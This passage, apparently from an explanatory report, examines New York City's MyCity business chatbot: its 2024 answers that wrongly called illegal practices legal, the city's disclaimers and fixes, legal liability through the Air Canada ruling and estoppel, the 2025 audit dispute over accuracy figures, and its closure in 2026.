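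In the published replies, the chatbot told owners that illegal practices were legal, but it never acknowledged a law and urged them to ignore it. The owners most at risk were therefore honest ones who asked because they wanted to follow the rules, since an owner who had already decided to take workers' tips had little reason to ask.

Nothing suggests that city officials wanted these answers, since they had advertised the chatbot as a way to avoid violations and fines. The chatbot produced likely sentences and had no plan for what a restaurant owner would do with them. There is no sign that it knew the truth or wanted anyone to believe otherwise, both of which lying requires, although an article by The Markup that Nieman Lab republished says that it "regularly lied to constituents".

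Nearly all the published errors gave owners and landlords more freedom than the law did. Much of this pattern may come from how the reporters worked rather than from a bias toward business. They were looking for answers that could cause harm, and an answer that lets an owner do something illegal is more newsworthy than one that forbids something legal. If the chatbot had told a café owner to get a permit she didn't need, she might have lost a few weeks and some money, but newspapers probably wouldn't have heard about it.

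## Disclaimers, repairs and legal responsibility

On 2 April 2024, four days after The Markup published its investigation, Katie Honan, a reporter for THE CITY, asked Mayor Adams why the chatbot was still online. She had found it running ten minutes earlier. Adams objected to her phrase "so wrong", saying that the chatbot was "wrong in some areas" and that the city would fix it. The chatbot stayed online while the city changed its warnings, its model and the range of questions it would answer.

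### The case for keeping it online

Adams argued that nobody can find every fault in a new technology before the public uses it. According to the transcript from the NYC Mayor's Office, he said developers should test as much as they can, but "you can't stay in the lab forever". He compared the chatbot to self-driving cars, which the city had just announced it would test. He accepted that a city might decide to take a tool down after such a test, but did not say how bad the answers would have to be. He wanted to repair the chatbot, and promised "the best chatbot system on the globe".

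His chief adviser, Ingrid Lewis-Martin, compared the chatbot to MapQuest. In its early days, she said, the driving-directions website told people to turn right when they should have turned left, and now it was almost perfect. Maria Torres-Springer, the deputy mayor responsible for economic development, said the city had for too long dealt with small businesses mainly through enforcement and fines, and had not made the rules clear to them. She described the chatbot as one remedy, along with fewer fines and better outreach, and said it would be "retrograde" to give up on it because the technology was hard.

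Torres-Springer had a point about the alternative. Without the chatbot, an owner who had no lawyer would have had to search some 2,000 web pages or guess, and guesses about the law are often wrong too.

The MapQuest comparison is weaker, because it leaves out how people discover a mistake. A driver who takes a wrong turn soon notices, but an employer who reads that he may keep part of his waiters' tips may learn the truth only from an inspector or a lawsuit. Until then, the waiters lose money, though they never used the chatbot. Public testing works best when users can recognize errors and report them, but people usually ask about a law because they don't know it. The NYC Department of Small Business Services counted just 16 questions or complaints about the whole business site in 2024, although users may have sent feedback in other ways.

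Lewis-Martin complained that the reporters should have brought their findings to the city first so that they could work "in partnership". Honan replied that the reporters had tried. Adams was more welcoming and said that the city wanted people to "kick the tires". But the reporters found these errors by typing ordinary questions about tips, cash and vouchers, and a city lawyer could have found them the same way before the launch.

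Fabien Levy, the deputy mayor for communications, objected that many of the questions were unrelated to small business. Honan pointed out that the chatbot had answered them anyway, and that a business owner might have tenants upstairs. When she asked whether telling staff about schedule changes was a small-business question, Adams agreed that it was.

### What the critics wanted

Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist who directs the Center for Responsible AI at New York University, called Adams's approach "reckless and irresponsible" and objected to the city releasing unproven software without oversight (Offenhartz, 2024, *New York City's AI chatbot has been telling businesses to break the law*). Jevin West, who studies misinformation at the University of Washington, said in the same article that people place a different level of trust in government, so officials have to consider what happens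 to someone who follows the chatbot's advice.

Rosalind Black of Legal Services NYC, who had found the errors on lockouts and rents, said the city should take the chatbot down if it could not run it responsibly and accurately, according to the news site DailyAI. Andrew Rigie of the NYC Hospitality Alliance, whose view was closer to the mayor's, commended the city for trying to help businesses with AI, "but it needs to work", he told Reuters. He said that having to go back to his lawyers to find out whether an answer was right "defeats the purpose".

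Rigie's criticism was probably the hardest for the administration to dismiss, because he shared its aim, represented the people it wanted to help, and judged the chatbot by whether it saved them work.

The city could also have taken the chatbot offline for repairs, then let a few dozen invited business owners try it while lawyers checked its replies. This would still have tested the chatbot outside the lab, as Adams wanted, with much less risk to workers and tenants. None of the officials at the press conference discussed this option.

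### Stronger warnings

The city began its repairs with the page around the chatbot. At launch, one column on the page listed limitations, including that the chatbot "may occasionally produce incorrect, harmful or biased content", according to Government Technology. Another column advertised "official NYC business information". Within days of the investigation, the city labeled the chatbot more prominently as a beta product and told users not to treat its responses as legal or professional advice, according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active*. At the press conference, Torres-Springer cited the warning about legal advice without mentioning that the city had just strengthened it.

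The new text was more candid, but the chatbot still told The Markup that people could use it for professional business advice.

The warning was also hard to reconcile with the launch promise of "actionable" information on codes and regulations, which most owners would struggle to distinguish from legal advice. Because the warning was general, it did not identify which answers were wrong, so an owner who took it seriously had to look up every one. Checking the link, as the page recommended, would not have settled the question about tips.

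### The newer model

After the upgrade from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 in May and June 2024, Fraser told the City Council that each new version is more capable and makes better decisions about what to output, according to citymeetings.nyc. This is plausible, because a stronger model is more likely to detect that a page about reporting tips doesn't cover who keeps them. But if the right page is missing from its source material, even a strong model can only refuse to answer or rely on its training.

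It is hard to tell how much the upgrade helped. In its log for 2024, SBS wrote "improved response quality" beside the April prompt adjustments, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, but gave no figure for any of them. New metrics appear in the log only in August, and their description mentions classifying users' questions, not checking the answers. OTI may have measured accuracy another way, but Fraser gave no error rate when Council Member Jennifer Gutiérrez asked how it was assessing and improving the chatbot.

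At the hearing on 30 September, Gutiérrez, who chaired the Council's technology committee, said that as recently as the week before, people had received inaccurate answers about how to start a business and where to find a permit. These errors are in one way more worrying than the housing errors, because the city had built the chatbot for exactly these questions. Kim had demonstrated one of the questions at the launch. Gutiérrez didn't quote the replies, so outsiders can't judge how serious the mistakes were, or whether the old model would have made more of them.

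Fraser replied that OTI had reviewed every instance of someone asking one of the questions in the news reports. He said there were very few outside the reported cases, by which he may have meant few wrong answers or few people asking. If few landlords had asked about vouchers, OTI would have found few wrong answers on the subject, even if the chatbot got the question wrong every time. If the city was deleting conversations after 30 days, as it had said, the review could only have covered a short period.

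### Narrower answers

In April, before it changed the model, the city had started to limit which questions the chatbot would answer. OTI told Reuters in the first week of that month that it expected to "significantly mitigate inaccurate answers" as soon as the following week. Microsoft said it was working with city staff to keep the replies "grounded on the city's official documentation", according to Offenhartz.

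On 11 April, Brick Underground asked the chatbot 13 questions from renters, and it declined to answer any of them for lack of information. It answered a few general questions about landlords' duties, but made a mistake about overnight heat. OTI had therefore partly kept its promise, but the chatbot avoided many errors by answering fewer questions.

The chatbot described its limits inconsistently. One refusal restricted its knowledge to "opening or operating a business", while another described its expertise as general information about city services, which is far broader. It also explained the rules on hot water, although it was supposed to keep to business topics. Most likely, the city had added loosely worded instructions to the prompt, and the model applied them unevenly.

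Groz (2025) wrote in *How Eric Adams's MyCity Portal Became a $100 Million Question Mark*, an investigation for the news site New York Focus, that by March 2025 the chatbot functioned "like a smart search engine for the site". It sent users back to the site's pages, links and dashboards.

This trade-off was sensible because a wrong answer about tips could leave an owner owing workers thousands of dollars, while getting no answer wastes only a minute. Directing people to the city's own text also makes invented rules less likely. But Kim had told owners at the launch that they would no longer have to go from page to page, and the chatbot was now sending them back to those pages.

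Groz described the chatbot in only one sentence and reported no test of it, so the description is weak evidence that its answers had become reliable. That month, OTI widened the chatbot's scope again by adding the 311 articles. City auditors tested it later that year and found that it still gave wrong answers and also refused questions it should have been able to answer.

### The Air Canada ruling

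On the March 2024 panel, before The Markup's investigation came out, Kim brought up a customer who had taken Air Canada to a tribunal over a wrong answer from its chatbot. "That can't happen to government," he said. He was thinking of public trust, but the case also raises the question of who pays when someone follows a chatbot's bad advice.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day Moffatt looked on Air Canada's website for a flight from Vancouver and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, discounts for people traveling because of a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers who had already traveled could apply for the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. The words "bereavement fares" in its reply linked to a page with the opposite rule, that the airline did not give the discount after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets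 and applied for the discount within the week. An Air Canada representative later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline refused the refund.

Moffatt took the claim to the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims in British Columbia. To prove negligent misrepresentation, Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed them a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it had made the statement negligently, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Rivers (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, found all of this proved. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. (The sum is C$20 too low, because the decision contains two slips in adding up the fares.)

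Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission". He wrote that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that it made no difference whether information came from a chatbot or a static page. Air Canada also argued that the right information was available elsewhere on its site. Rivers answered that the airline had not explained why customers should check one part of its website against another.

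New York told its users to do this. In the decision, Rivers mentions no warning beside Air Canada's chatbot, so he had no reason to consider how one would have affected the case. The airline tried to rely on terms in its contract with passengers, but Rivers rejected that defense because the airline never gave the tribunal a copy of them. A company that has a clear disclaimer and submits it as evidence might do better.

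The ruling does not bind courts in New York and, as a commentary in Business Law Today notes, is "not a court decision". Rivers also based the duty of care on the commercial relationship between an airline and its customer, whereas the city provided its information for free. Moffatt sought money from the chatbot's operator, but a restaurant owner who followed the New York chatbot's advice would more likely be defending against a fine or a claim for back pay, and would need a court to accept the chatbot's answer as an excuse.

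### Relying on the city's answer in New York

The owner's most obvious defense would be estoppel, a doctrine that stops someone from going back on a statement or act after another person has reasonably relied on it. New York courts almost never apply estoppel against the government.

The leading case concerns a mistake in a building permit, which is much more formal than a chatbot's reply. In 1985 the developer Parkview Associates wanted to put up a tower at Park Avenue and 96th Street in Manhattan. The law limited new buildings within 150 feet of the avenue to 19 stories or 210 feet in height, whichever was less. The city's Department of Buildings misread a zoning map, thought the limit applied only within 100 feet, and issued a permit that allowed 31 stories beyond that distance. It ordered a halt to work on the excess floors in July 1986, after substantial construction.

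In *Parkview Associates v. City of New York*, New York's highest court ruled unanimously for the city (Bellacosa, 1988). It held that a mistaken permit does not stop a city from correcting its error, even when the result is harsh. The court allowed exceptions in "the rarest cases", but Parkview did not qualify because "reasonable diligence" would have led it to the zoning resolution, whose text gave the correct distance and overrode the map.

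An owner who had relied on the chatbot would have a weaker case than Parkview. A permit is an official decision about one building, while the chatbot's reply was general information from a pilot project. The correct rule was also easier to find, since state labor law plainly forbids employers to take tips.

Appeals courts have applied the same rule to advice from city and state employees:

- In 2014, a company president said that an employee of the state's environmental agency had told him he could ignore a 30-day limit for challenging a permit. The court refused to hold the agency to that advice, according to New York Appellate Digest's *Equitable Estoppel Against NYS Department of Environmental Conservation* (2014).
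- In 2015, a plaintiff blamed a missed deadline in a foreclosure case on a municipal employee's promise to hold some papers. The court held that "erroneous advice by a governmental employee" creates no exception, as New York Appellate Digest's *Promise Made or Advice Given by a Municipal Employee* (2015) reports.
- In 2023, the judges in the Appellate Division, Second Department's *Matter of Taranto v City of Glen Cove* (2023) still described the exception as narrow, and ruled that the petitioner had not met it.

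These cases complicate a criticism from Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University. He told Offenhartz that a city loses accountability when it replaces a person with a chatbot. Owners lost little protection under estoppel, because a city clerk's wrong answer would rarely have protected them either. A chatbot user might even have better proof, since they can save a screenshot, as Moffatt did, while people seldom record a conversation at a counter. But a clerk can ask what kind of business the owner runs, and may remember the mistake and call back.

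Property owners do sometimes win against the city. In one case, a city employee let an owner sign up to repay back taxes in installments after foreclosure. An appeals court found that the city had misled the owner, according to New York Appellate Digest's *City Estopped from Denying Property Owner the Opportunity to Seek Discretionary Relief*. The owner won only the chance to ask for relief, which the city could still refuse.

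A plumber's case from 2019 is closer to the chatbot's. The Department of Buildings charged the plumber with breaking its filing procedures when he did emergency repairs during its move to a new online filing portal. A judge at the city's administrative tribunal ruled against him, but he won on appeal because he had reasonably relied on the department's service updates and web pages, according to Landlord v. Tenant's *Plumber Who Performed Emergency Work Didn't Violate DOB Procedures*. So a business in New York can sometimes defend itself by pointing to a city website. However, the department was enforcing its own procedure, which it had described on its own pages. The chatbot's worst answers contradicted laws that the city couldn't waive, and the false statements may not have appeared on any city page.

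Courts are also stricter when the mistake concerns what the law allows. In 2016, New York's highest court ruled that a developer who had spent money relying on an invalid permit should apply for a variance, an official exception to zoning rules. Sterk (2016), in *Zoning Estoppel*, considers this consistent with earlier law but sometimes problematic for "innocent" developers. Variances apply only to zoning, so an employer who has taken workers' tips can't apply for one.

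Even a successful estoppel argument would work only against the city. It would not protect an employer from a waiter suing for his tips or from a state labor inspector, because neither made the employer any promise. A landlord who turned away a tenant with a voucher would face the same problem if the tenant sued.

The estoppel cases don't settle whether an owner could use a screenshot as evidence of good faith to reduce a penalty, as a defense to a criminal charge such as the misdemeanor of locking out a tenant, or to sue the city for the loss. Different rules govern each of these. No business is known to have broken the law on the chatbot's advice, so there is no known ruling on the legal effect of such a screenshot.

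### What a disclaimer changes

A disclaimer does not make an illegal act legal or reduce the rights of the worker or tenant harmed by it. Its main legal effect would be on whether the owner's reliance on the chatbot was reasonable. After April 2024, the city could have answered any owner's complaint by pointing to a page that told users to double-check the replies and not to treat them as legal advice. An owner who used the chatbot in its first months could at least have replied that the page promised official information and warned only of occasional errors. Under the Parkview decision, neither owner would have been likely to win, but the early user would have had the better argument.

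The warning therefore protected the city more than the people who used the chatbot. It could help an owner who read it and then checked the law, but it mostly worsened the already bad position of an owner who skipped it or checked only the link.

### Proposals to make operators liable

Six weeks after the press conference, State Senator Kristen Gonzalez proposed to change this. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S9381* (2024) would have barred chatbot operators with more than 20 employees, expressly including government entities, from disclaiming liability for materially wrong information that caused financial loss or other demonstrable harm. An operator could have avoided liability by correcting the information and remedying most or all of the harm within 30 days of learning about it. The bill exempted developers that only license their technology to an operator, so in New York's case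 the responsibility would most likely have fallen on the city rather than OpenAI or Microsoft.

The bill never left committee. In February 2025, Gonzalez introduced a new version, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2025). It dropped the 20-employee threshold and added that operators could not escape liability merely by telling users they were dealing with a chatbot. The new version went back to committee in January 2026, according to the bill tracker PRIA.

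Another bill, S7263, would bar operators, again including government entities, from letting a chatbot give "substantive" advice that only a lawyer or other licensed professional may give, and would let anyone harmed sue, according to Perkins Coie's *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors*. It is unclear what counts as "substantive" and where the practice of law begins. Telling an employer that the law lets him take tips might count as legal advice, or only as false general information. The firm expects that the risk of lawsuits could lead operators to restrict or abandon chatbots that give legal information. The bill had not passed when the Senate sent it to its Rules Committee on 5 June 2026, according to LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025).

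## How accurate it was in 2025

By the summer of 2025, the chatbot ran on GPT-4o, declined many questions it would once have answered, and covered 311 topics as well as business rules. In the last weeks of the Adams administration, OTI and the NYC Comptroller's auditors disagreed about whether it had become accurate. Both relied heavily on the same weekly reports, in which OTI staff reviewed users' questions and the chatbot's replies.

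In its response of 19 December 2025, OTI told the auditors that the chatbot was over 95 percent accurate from week to week, had "nearly zero hallucinations", and drew negative feedback on about 2.25 percent of its responses. The auditors published their report eleven days later. They recalculated the accuracy for August as 84.8 to 92.7 percent and pointed out that 71 percent of user votes on the chatbot's answers were negative. In the auditors' own tests, the chatbot refused to answer a question about restaurant trash and then answered the same question.

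Without the audit, New Yorkers would probably have seen none of these figures. The NYC Office of Technology & Innovation's 2025 entry on the chatbot gives no accuracy rate, and the office does not ask agencies to report one for their algorithmic tools.

### Accurate out of how many?

OTI and the auditors both calculated accuracy by dividing the number of accurate replies by a total, but they used different totals. OTI used the figure labeled "Count of User Prompts Recorded (Q&R)" in its weekly report, while the auditors used the number of questions asked, which was larger.

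Suppose users ask the chatbot 250 questions in a week, about the average for July and August 2025. OTI's records contain 223 of them, and its staff judge 212 of the replies accurate. OTI's method gives 212 out of 223, or 95 percent, while the auditors' method gives 212 out of 250, or 84.8 percent. Both methods count the same replies as accurate, and the results differ only because OTI's total omits 27 questions.

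The auditors did not explain what happened to the missing questions. If OTI's system lost them at random, the chatbot probably did about as well on them as on the rest, and OTI's rate would be the better estimate. If the chatbot crashed or returned nothing, the people who asked got no help, and the auditors were right to count those questions as failures. The auditors' rate treats every missing question as a failure, so it is best read as a lower limit. In the invented week, the true rate could be from 84.8 percent, if the chatbot failed all 27, to 95.6 percent, if it got them all right.

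Even this range assumes that OTI's staff judged the replies correctly. The auditors changed the total but kept OTI's count of accurate replies, and neither side published the criteria for that count. A reviewer who only compared each reply with the page it cited might miss errors that someone who knew the law would catch. The 2024 reply about tips, for example, reported the city's page correctly but then drew a false conclusion from it.

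The auditors also objected that OTI's rate did not include replies it had classed as having "Room for Improvement". Presumably they meant that OTI had left these replies out of the calculation, so they could not lower the rate. A reply might be classed this way because it had a clumsy sentence or because it omitted an important exception. The auditors did not report how many of these replies there were, so outsiders cannot adjust the rate to account for them.

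One of OTI's reports analyzed 48 questions that the chatbot should have been able to answer. The chatbot had failed to answer 23 of them, including five about childcare, although the childcare application was the most developed part of MyCity. It also gave no answer when someone asked who the mayor was.

The auditors did not say how OTI had picked the 48 questions, so the 23 refusals do not show that the chatbot refused half of all reasonable questions. But 23 is a large number compared with a weekly total of about 250. If the report covered an ordinary week and OTI had counted these refusals as inaccurate, its accuracy rate for that week could not have been much above 91 percent. OTI claimed more than 95 percent every week, so it probably either left refusals out or did not count them as errors. If "Q&R" meant questions that had received a real response, refusals might also explain many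 of the missing questions.

In that case both rates would be useful. OTI's is closer to how often the chatbot's answers are right, which matters to a restaurant owner who has just read one. The auditors' is closer to how many of the people who asked a question got a correct answer, which a city also needs to know when deciding whether to keep paying for the chatbot.

Neither rate reflects how much harm an error could do. If one question in a hundred was about housing vouchers and the chatbot got it wrong every time, as it did for ten Markup staff members in 2024, its overall accuracy would fall by only one percentage point. It could give every landlord the wrong answer about vouchers and still score well over 95 percent if it correctly answered enough easy questions about subjects such as parking and garbage.

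### Seventy votes

Users could rate an answer with a thumbs up or thumbs down, or fill in a form with a rating of one to five stars and a comment. In July and August 2025, they asked more than 2,200 questions and gave 70 thumb ratings, 50 of them thumbs down. The table uses 2,200 as the total number of questions.

| Feedback | Number | Share of votes | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs down | 50 | 71.4% | 2.3% |
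| Thumbs up | 20 | 28.6% | 0.9% |
| No vote | About 2,130 | | 96.8% |

OTI's figure of about 2.25 percent very likely comes from these same 50 votes, since 50 is 2.25 percent of 2,222. The auditors replied that OTI was assuming everyone who had not voted was satisfied. They added that in its own weekly reports OTI had calculated negative feedback as a share of votes, as the auditors did. OTI seems to have changed its method when it replied to the audit. Under the new method, positive feedback would have been 0.9 percent, which OTI did not mention.

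OTI accused the auditors of grossly inflating the need for improvement. The auditors replied that their numbers came solely from user feedback and that they had not extrapolated them to anyone else. That is fair, but readers may well apply the 71 percent figure to all users. Users voted on the answers to only about 3 percent of questions, and people who vote are often those with a complaint. Depending on what users thought of the remaining answers, the share that left someone dissatisfied could have been anywhere from 2 to 99 percent.

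A thumbs down also does not mean the answer was wrong. The 19 of 70 respondents who marked the response unhelpful may have been reacting to a refusal, a slow reply or a page of text that missed the point. A café owner might give a thumbs down to a correct answer because it meant paying for another permit.

Users may also approve of wrong answers. An employer told that he may keep part of his workers' tips might click the thumbs up, so the most harmful kind of error is the least likely to show up in the votes.

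### What OTI meant by a hallucination

OTI defined hallucinations broadly. According to a note in the NYC Comptroller's report, they included any response that was false, made up, or from outside the MyCity Business and 311 content. They also included "ungrounding", which OTI defined as a response detached from factual or contextual reality that leads to misleading or incorrect information.

Under this definition, a true answer could still count as a hallucination. If the chatbot had correctly stated that employers may not take tips, but had drawn this from its training because no city page contained it, OTI's reviewers should have counted the answer as a hallucination. The definition is reasonable for an official service, since nobody at the city would have checked the statement's source.

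Under this definition, any false statement about the law would be a hallucination, so by claiming "nearly zero" hallucinations, OTI was in effect claiming that the chatbot almost never said anything false. But by OTI's own accuracy figure, up to 5 percent of replies were not accurate. Both claims can be true only if nearly all of those replies failed in another way, such as by being incomplete or needlessly refusing to answer.

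That is possible, because a chatbot that often declines to answer has fewer chances to invent a rule. Alternatively, reviewers may have applied the definition more narrowly than OTI wrote it, recording a hallucination only when a reply looked obviously made up. OTI's reports for July and August did list inaccurate responses among the problems it needed to fix. The auditors did not publish the weekly hallucination counts, so outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right.

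### The auditors' own tests

The auditors questioned the chatbot themselves to see whether OTI had fixed earlier problems. They asked about city procedures, tried questions that news reports had shown it getting wrong, tested it in languages other than English, and checked how it handled inappropriate content.

The auditors' clearest example was a question about whether a restaurant could put out its trash five feet from its property line. The chatbot first refused with its stock reply that it was limited to city government topics, although trash is a typical one. When the auditors asked again in the same words, it gave a detailed answer. They did not say whether the answer was correct.

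The chatbot's answers also seemed to depend on wording. It gave no useful reply to "any summer camp park program for kid 5 year old", but it answered in detail when the auditors changed the ending to "5 year old kid". Typing "nyc" instead of "NYC" also affected the results. The auditors warned that this could disadvantage people with learning disabilities and people who speak English as a second language.

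This is a serious concern in a city with so many residents who are not proficient in English, but the examples are too limited to establish it. As with the two spellings of "NYC", the difference could be due to chance. If the chatbot refused the summer camp question half the time regardless of the wording, asking it twice would produce a refusal followed by an answer a quarter of the time.

OTI acknowledged the inconsistency and said that generative AI, meaning AI that writes new text, can give different answers to the same question. It told the auditors that it had fixed some of the problems and updated the chatbot's page to warn that answers might be inaccurate or incomplete. It also said it aimed for 100 percent accuracy through continual tuning and testing.

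OTI's explanation of the technology is correct, but it excuses only differences in wording. Two replies can phrase the rule on trash differently and be equally useful, but a refusal is less useful than a detailed answer, and an owner who got the refusal had no way of knowing that a second try would work. The auditors cited guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that develops measurement standards, that AI systems should be reliable and consistent. NIST's framework describes validation as objective evidence that a system meets the "requirements for a specific intended use". The city had advertised the MyCity chatbot as a way for business owners to avoid fines, so a failure that would be trivial in a chatbot for writing poems matters more in this one.

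The auditors also questioned OTI's weekly reports because the one for August recorded no inconsistent responses. But OTI's staff were reading questions from real users, who seldom word a question exactly as someone else does. Staff could have read every conversation in a week without seeing two replies to an identical question, so they may have honestly reported zero because their method was unlikely to reveal inconsistencies.

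OTI's broadest objection was that the auditors relied on "isolated examples without proportional context". The auditors partly conceded this when describing their methods, writing that their test results were "not projectable to their respective populations". They had not drawn a random sample of questions, so their results show that the chatbot could still fail on simple questions two years after its launch, but not how often it failed across all its answers.

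The auditors wrote that they had found both inaccurate and inconsistent answers, but every example they described is a refusal or an inconsistency. They tested questions from the earlier news reports but did not report what the chatbot said about tips, cash or vouchers. The audit therefore does not show whether the chatbot was still telling business owners in 2025 that they could break the law.

### Slow replies

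The chatbot was also slow, according to OTI's own performance tests. The button that opened it on MyCity's landing page took more than 24 seconds to load. For questions about 311 services, the 90th-percentile response time was between 12.4 and 16.2 seconds, so one reply in ten took at least that long. The auditors compared these times with a city policy that calls for an average under 3 seconds and a 90th percentile under 5.

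OTI replied that the auditors had applied the wrong part of the policy. It classed these as complex transactions, for which the limits are 30 seconds on average and 50 seconds at the 90th percentile. The auditors answered that clicking on the chatbot without submitting a question is a simple transaction.

The auditors had the better argument about the button, since opening a chat window involves no search and no document. OTI's case is stronger for the replies, because the policy applies the longer limits to pages that use web services, and the chatbot sent each question to a language model on Microsoft's cloud. OTI also called Google Lighthouse, which the auditors had used to test other parts of MyCity, immature and unreliable, but this does not affect the chatbot's times, which came from OTI.

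An owner who had waited 15 seconds to learn that the chatbot had no information was less likely to ask again. The delays are not direct evidence about accuracy, since a slow reply can be correct.

### The argument over red-teaming

The auditors' last recommendation was that OTI red-team the chatbot, which means deliberately probing it for flaws such as inaccurate or inconsistent responses. OTI disagreed with all seven recommendations, according to the New York City Comptroller's *MyCity Portal Development and Implementation* (2025), a short summary of the audit. It disagreed with this one because it said it was already red-teaming the chatbot.

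As evidence, OTI cited its weekly reviews, in which staff checked replies for accuracy, relevance and bias and adjusted the chatbot when they found a high-priority problem. It also monitored the chatbot for spam, offensive content and attempted fraud. For red-teaming itself, OTI gave the auditors a one-page summary of a 2023 test. The auditors could not tell from it whether the testers had looked for inaccurate or inconsistent answers, or how often they had tested.

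Weekly reviews are useful, but unlike red teaming, they cover only what users happened to ask that week. If one landlord a month asked about locking out a tenant, an error might go unnoticed until someone had acted on it. A red team would ask about lockouts on its first day, in several phrasings, because a wrong answer could leave a family homeless. The reporters who tested the chatbot in 2024 did something similar.

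The 2023 test was also a poor guide to the chatbot's accuracy in 2025. Since then the city had changed the model, rewritten the prompt and added the 311 articles, and each change could have introduced new errors. Even after the test, the chatbot was still giving wrong answers about tips and cash in March 2024.

OTI also responded to this recommendation by repeating that the chatbot was accurate, now putting the rate at 95 to 99 percent. But red-teaming serves a different purpose from measuring accuracy. NAAIMES, an international network of government AI institutes, describes red-teaming as adversarial probing to identify vulnerabilities and leaves it out of its guidance on running evaluations (NAAIMES, 2026). A chatbot with a high accuracy rate can still give bad answers, and a red team that finds 30 of them has not shown that they are common.

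The New York City Office of Technology and Innovation (OTI) was doing all this before it had finished its own rules for such work. In October 2025, its *New York City AI Action Plan Annual Progress Report* still listed two relevant tasks as "In Progress": a process for assessing the risks of AI projects and the monitoring of AI tools already in operation. OTI had drafted procedures for both and tried them on several agencies' projects. In August 2026, state auditors found that OTI had still not finished its work on monitoring accuracy and bias, according to the news site Smart Cities Dive.

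OTI had no settled standard to copy. When NIST asked for comments on draft guidance in early 2026, its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* said that consistent practices for evaluating AI were "only beginning to emerge". But the city didn't need a standard to count how often the chatbot got the law right, because it had lawyers who knew the answers.

### What a sound test would need

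The city could have tested the chatbot well by drawing 400 questions at random from those people had actually asked, removing personal details, and putting the same 400 to every new version. If a version answered 95 percent correctly, the margin of error would be about 2 percentage points either way, small enough to distinguish OTI's 95 percent from the auditors' 84.8 percent.

Real questions matter in a test because people do not write like officials. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write 22,066 questions about British government services in the style of posts on public forums, mainly Reddit, and kept part of the set private. New York would also have needed to keep some of its questions private, because staff who know the test can adjust the prompt until the chatbot passes it, without improving anything else.

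A random sample would contain few questions about lockouts or tips, so the test would need a second, fairly long list of questions about the laws whose violation does the most harm. Even if the chatbot made no harmful errors on 300 such questions, the city could be only about 95 percent confident that the true rate of such errors was below 1 in 100.

Lawyers would then have to check the answers, ideally with two reviewing each one separately, without knowing which version of the chatbot had produced it. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had two specialists review all 4,354 draft questions for *CIVI*, a test of AI search tools, and dropped any that either specialist rejected, leaving 4,097. Their paper cites the New York chatbot as an example of the harm wrong answers can do. The lawyers would also need to update the correct answers when the law changed, or the test would mark the chatbot wrong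 for giving current information, such as a new minimum wage.

Liu and colleagues also tested five volunteers, who averaged 92.7 percent on 150 of the questions with a search engine and unlimited time. The best of the ten AI models got 77.3 percent of the same questions right. Newer models have since overtaken all ten. These scores are not comparable with OTI's, because the questions were multiple choice and a reply counted only if it selected every correct option and no wrong one. But they lend some support to OTI's complaint about being measured against "100 percent perfection". The fairer comparison for New York would have been with a business owner searching the city's website, or with a 311 operator.

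Each question would need to be asked several times, since the trash question showed that once is not enough. If the chatbot answers a question wrongly one time in five, asking once will miss the error 80 percent of the time, but asking ten times will miss it only about 11 percent of the time. Repeating questions does not replace adding new ones, because asking 40 questions ten times each gives 400 replies but covers only 40 subjects. NIST has published a statistical method that accounts for this. It estimates a model's accuracy on the wider range of questions it might face, and the uncertainty of that estimate.

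This would have been feasible. Five runs of 400 questions would have produced 2,000 replies, which one lawyer could have read in about 100 hours at three minutes each.

Finally, the results would need separate counts:

- **Refusals:** The chatbot declines a question. Declining to discuss the weather is correct, while declining to discuss restaurant trash is a failure, so these two cases need their own totals.
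- **Errors:** The answer is false or leaves out something important, but the likely cost is small, such as a wasted trip to the wrong office.
- **Harmful errors:** Someone who followed the answer could break the law, lose money or a home, or cause another person to.

Majithia and colleagues report refusals separately for a similar reason. A single accuracy rate would not distinguish a chatbot that refused ten questions in a hundred from one that wrongly told ten landlords they could lock out their tenants. A refusal keeps a user from acting on false information, but a chatbot that refuses too often isn't useful.

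Recording why each error happened would also help. Liu and colleagues did this by giving the model the right web page and asking again. If it still failed, it had misinterpreted the text. If it succeeded, they checked whether it had originally skipped the search, searched without finding the page, or found the page and still answered wrongly. New York's staff could have used the same procedure to learn whether to write a missing page, repair the search or change the model.

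The city would have had to decide before the test which results would make it take the chatbot offline. Neither Adams nor OTI ever said how many harmful errors would be too many.

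## Why Mamdani closed it and what that saved

A member of Mamdani's transition team had seen the reporting on the chatbot by The Markup and THE CITY and suggested to him that closing it could save money. Mamdani's spokesperson, Dora Pekec, gave this account in a text message, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot we caught telling businesses*. She didn't name the team member or say when the conversation took place. Hers is the only known account, and she gave it to one of the newsrooms she credited, but nothing contradicts it.

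The city audit could also have prompted the idea, since it came out in the last days of Adams's term, but Pekec did not mention it. The auditors advised OTI to test the chatbot more rigorously and to review whether to continue, change or end MyCity as a whole, but they did not ask OTI to close the chatbot.

### The press conference and the takedown

Mamdani spoke about the budget gap at City Hall on 28 January 2026. Guttenplan (2026) points out in *Mamdani Goes From a Winter Storm to a Fiscal One* that Comptroller Mark Levine had disclosed the gap nearly two weeks earlier. Mamdani added the name "Adams Budget Crisis" and an argument about who was to blame. City & State (2026), a magazine about New York politics, called the event "a moment to deflect blame".

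When a reporter asked Mamdani what he would cut, he said his staff were going through every dollar the city spends. Another complained that his answers sounded like "therapy speak". A third noted that his preliminary budget was less than three weeks away and asked whether he could name any efficiency. He then offered the chatbot as "just a small glimpse" of the mismanagement his team was finding, according to the transcript from the NYC Mayor's Office. The next reporter said there had to be something besides a $500,000 chatbot, and Mamdani again spoke of going through every dollar.

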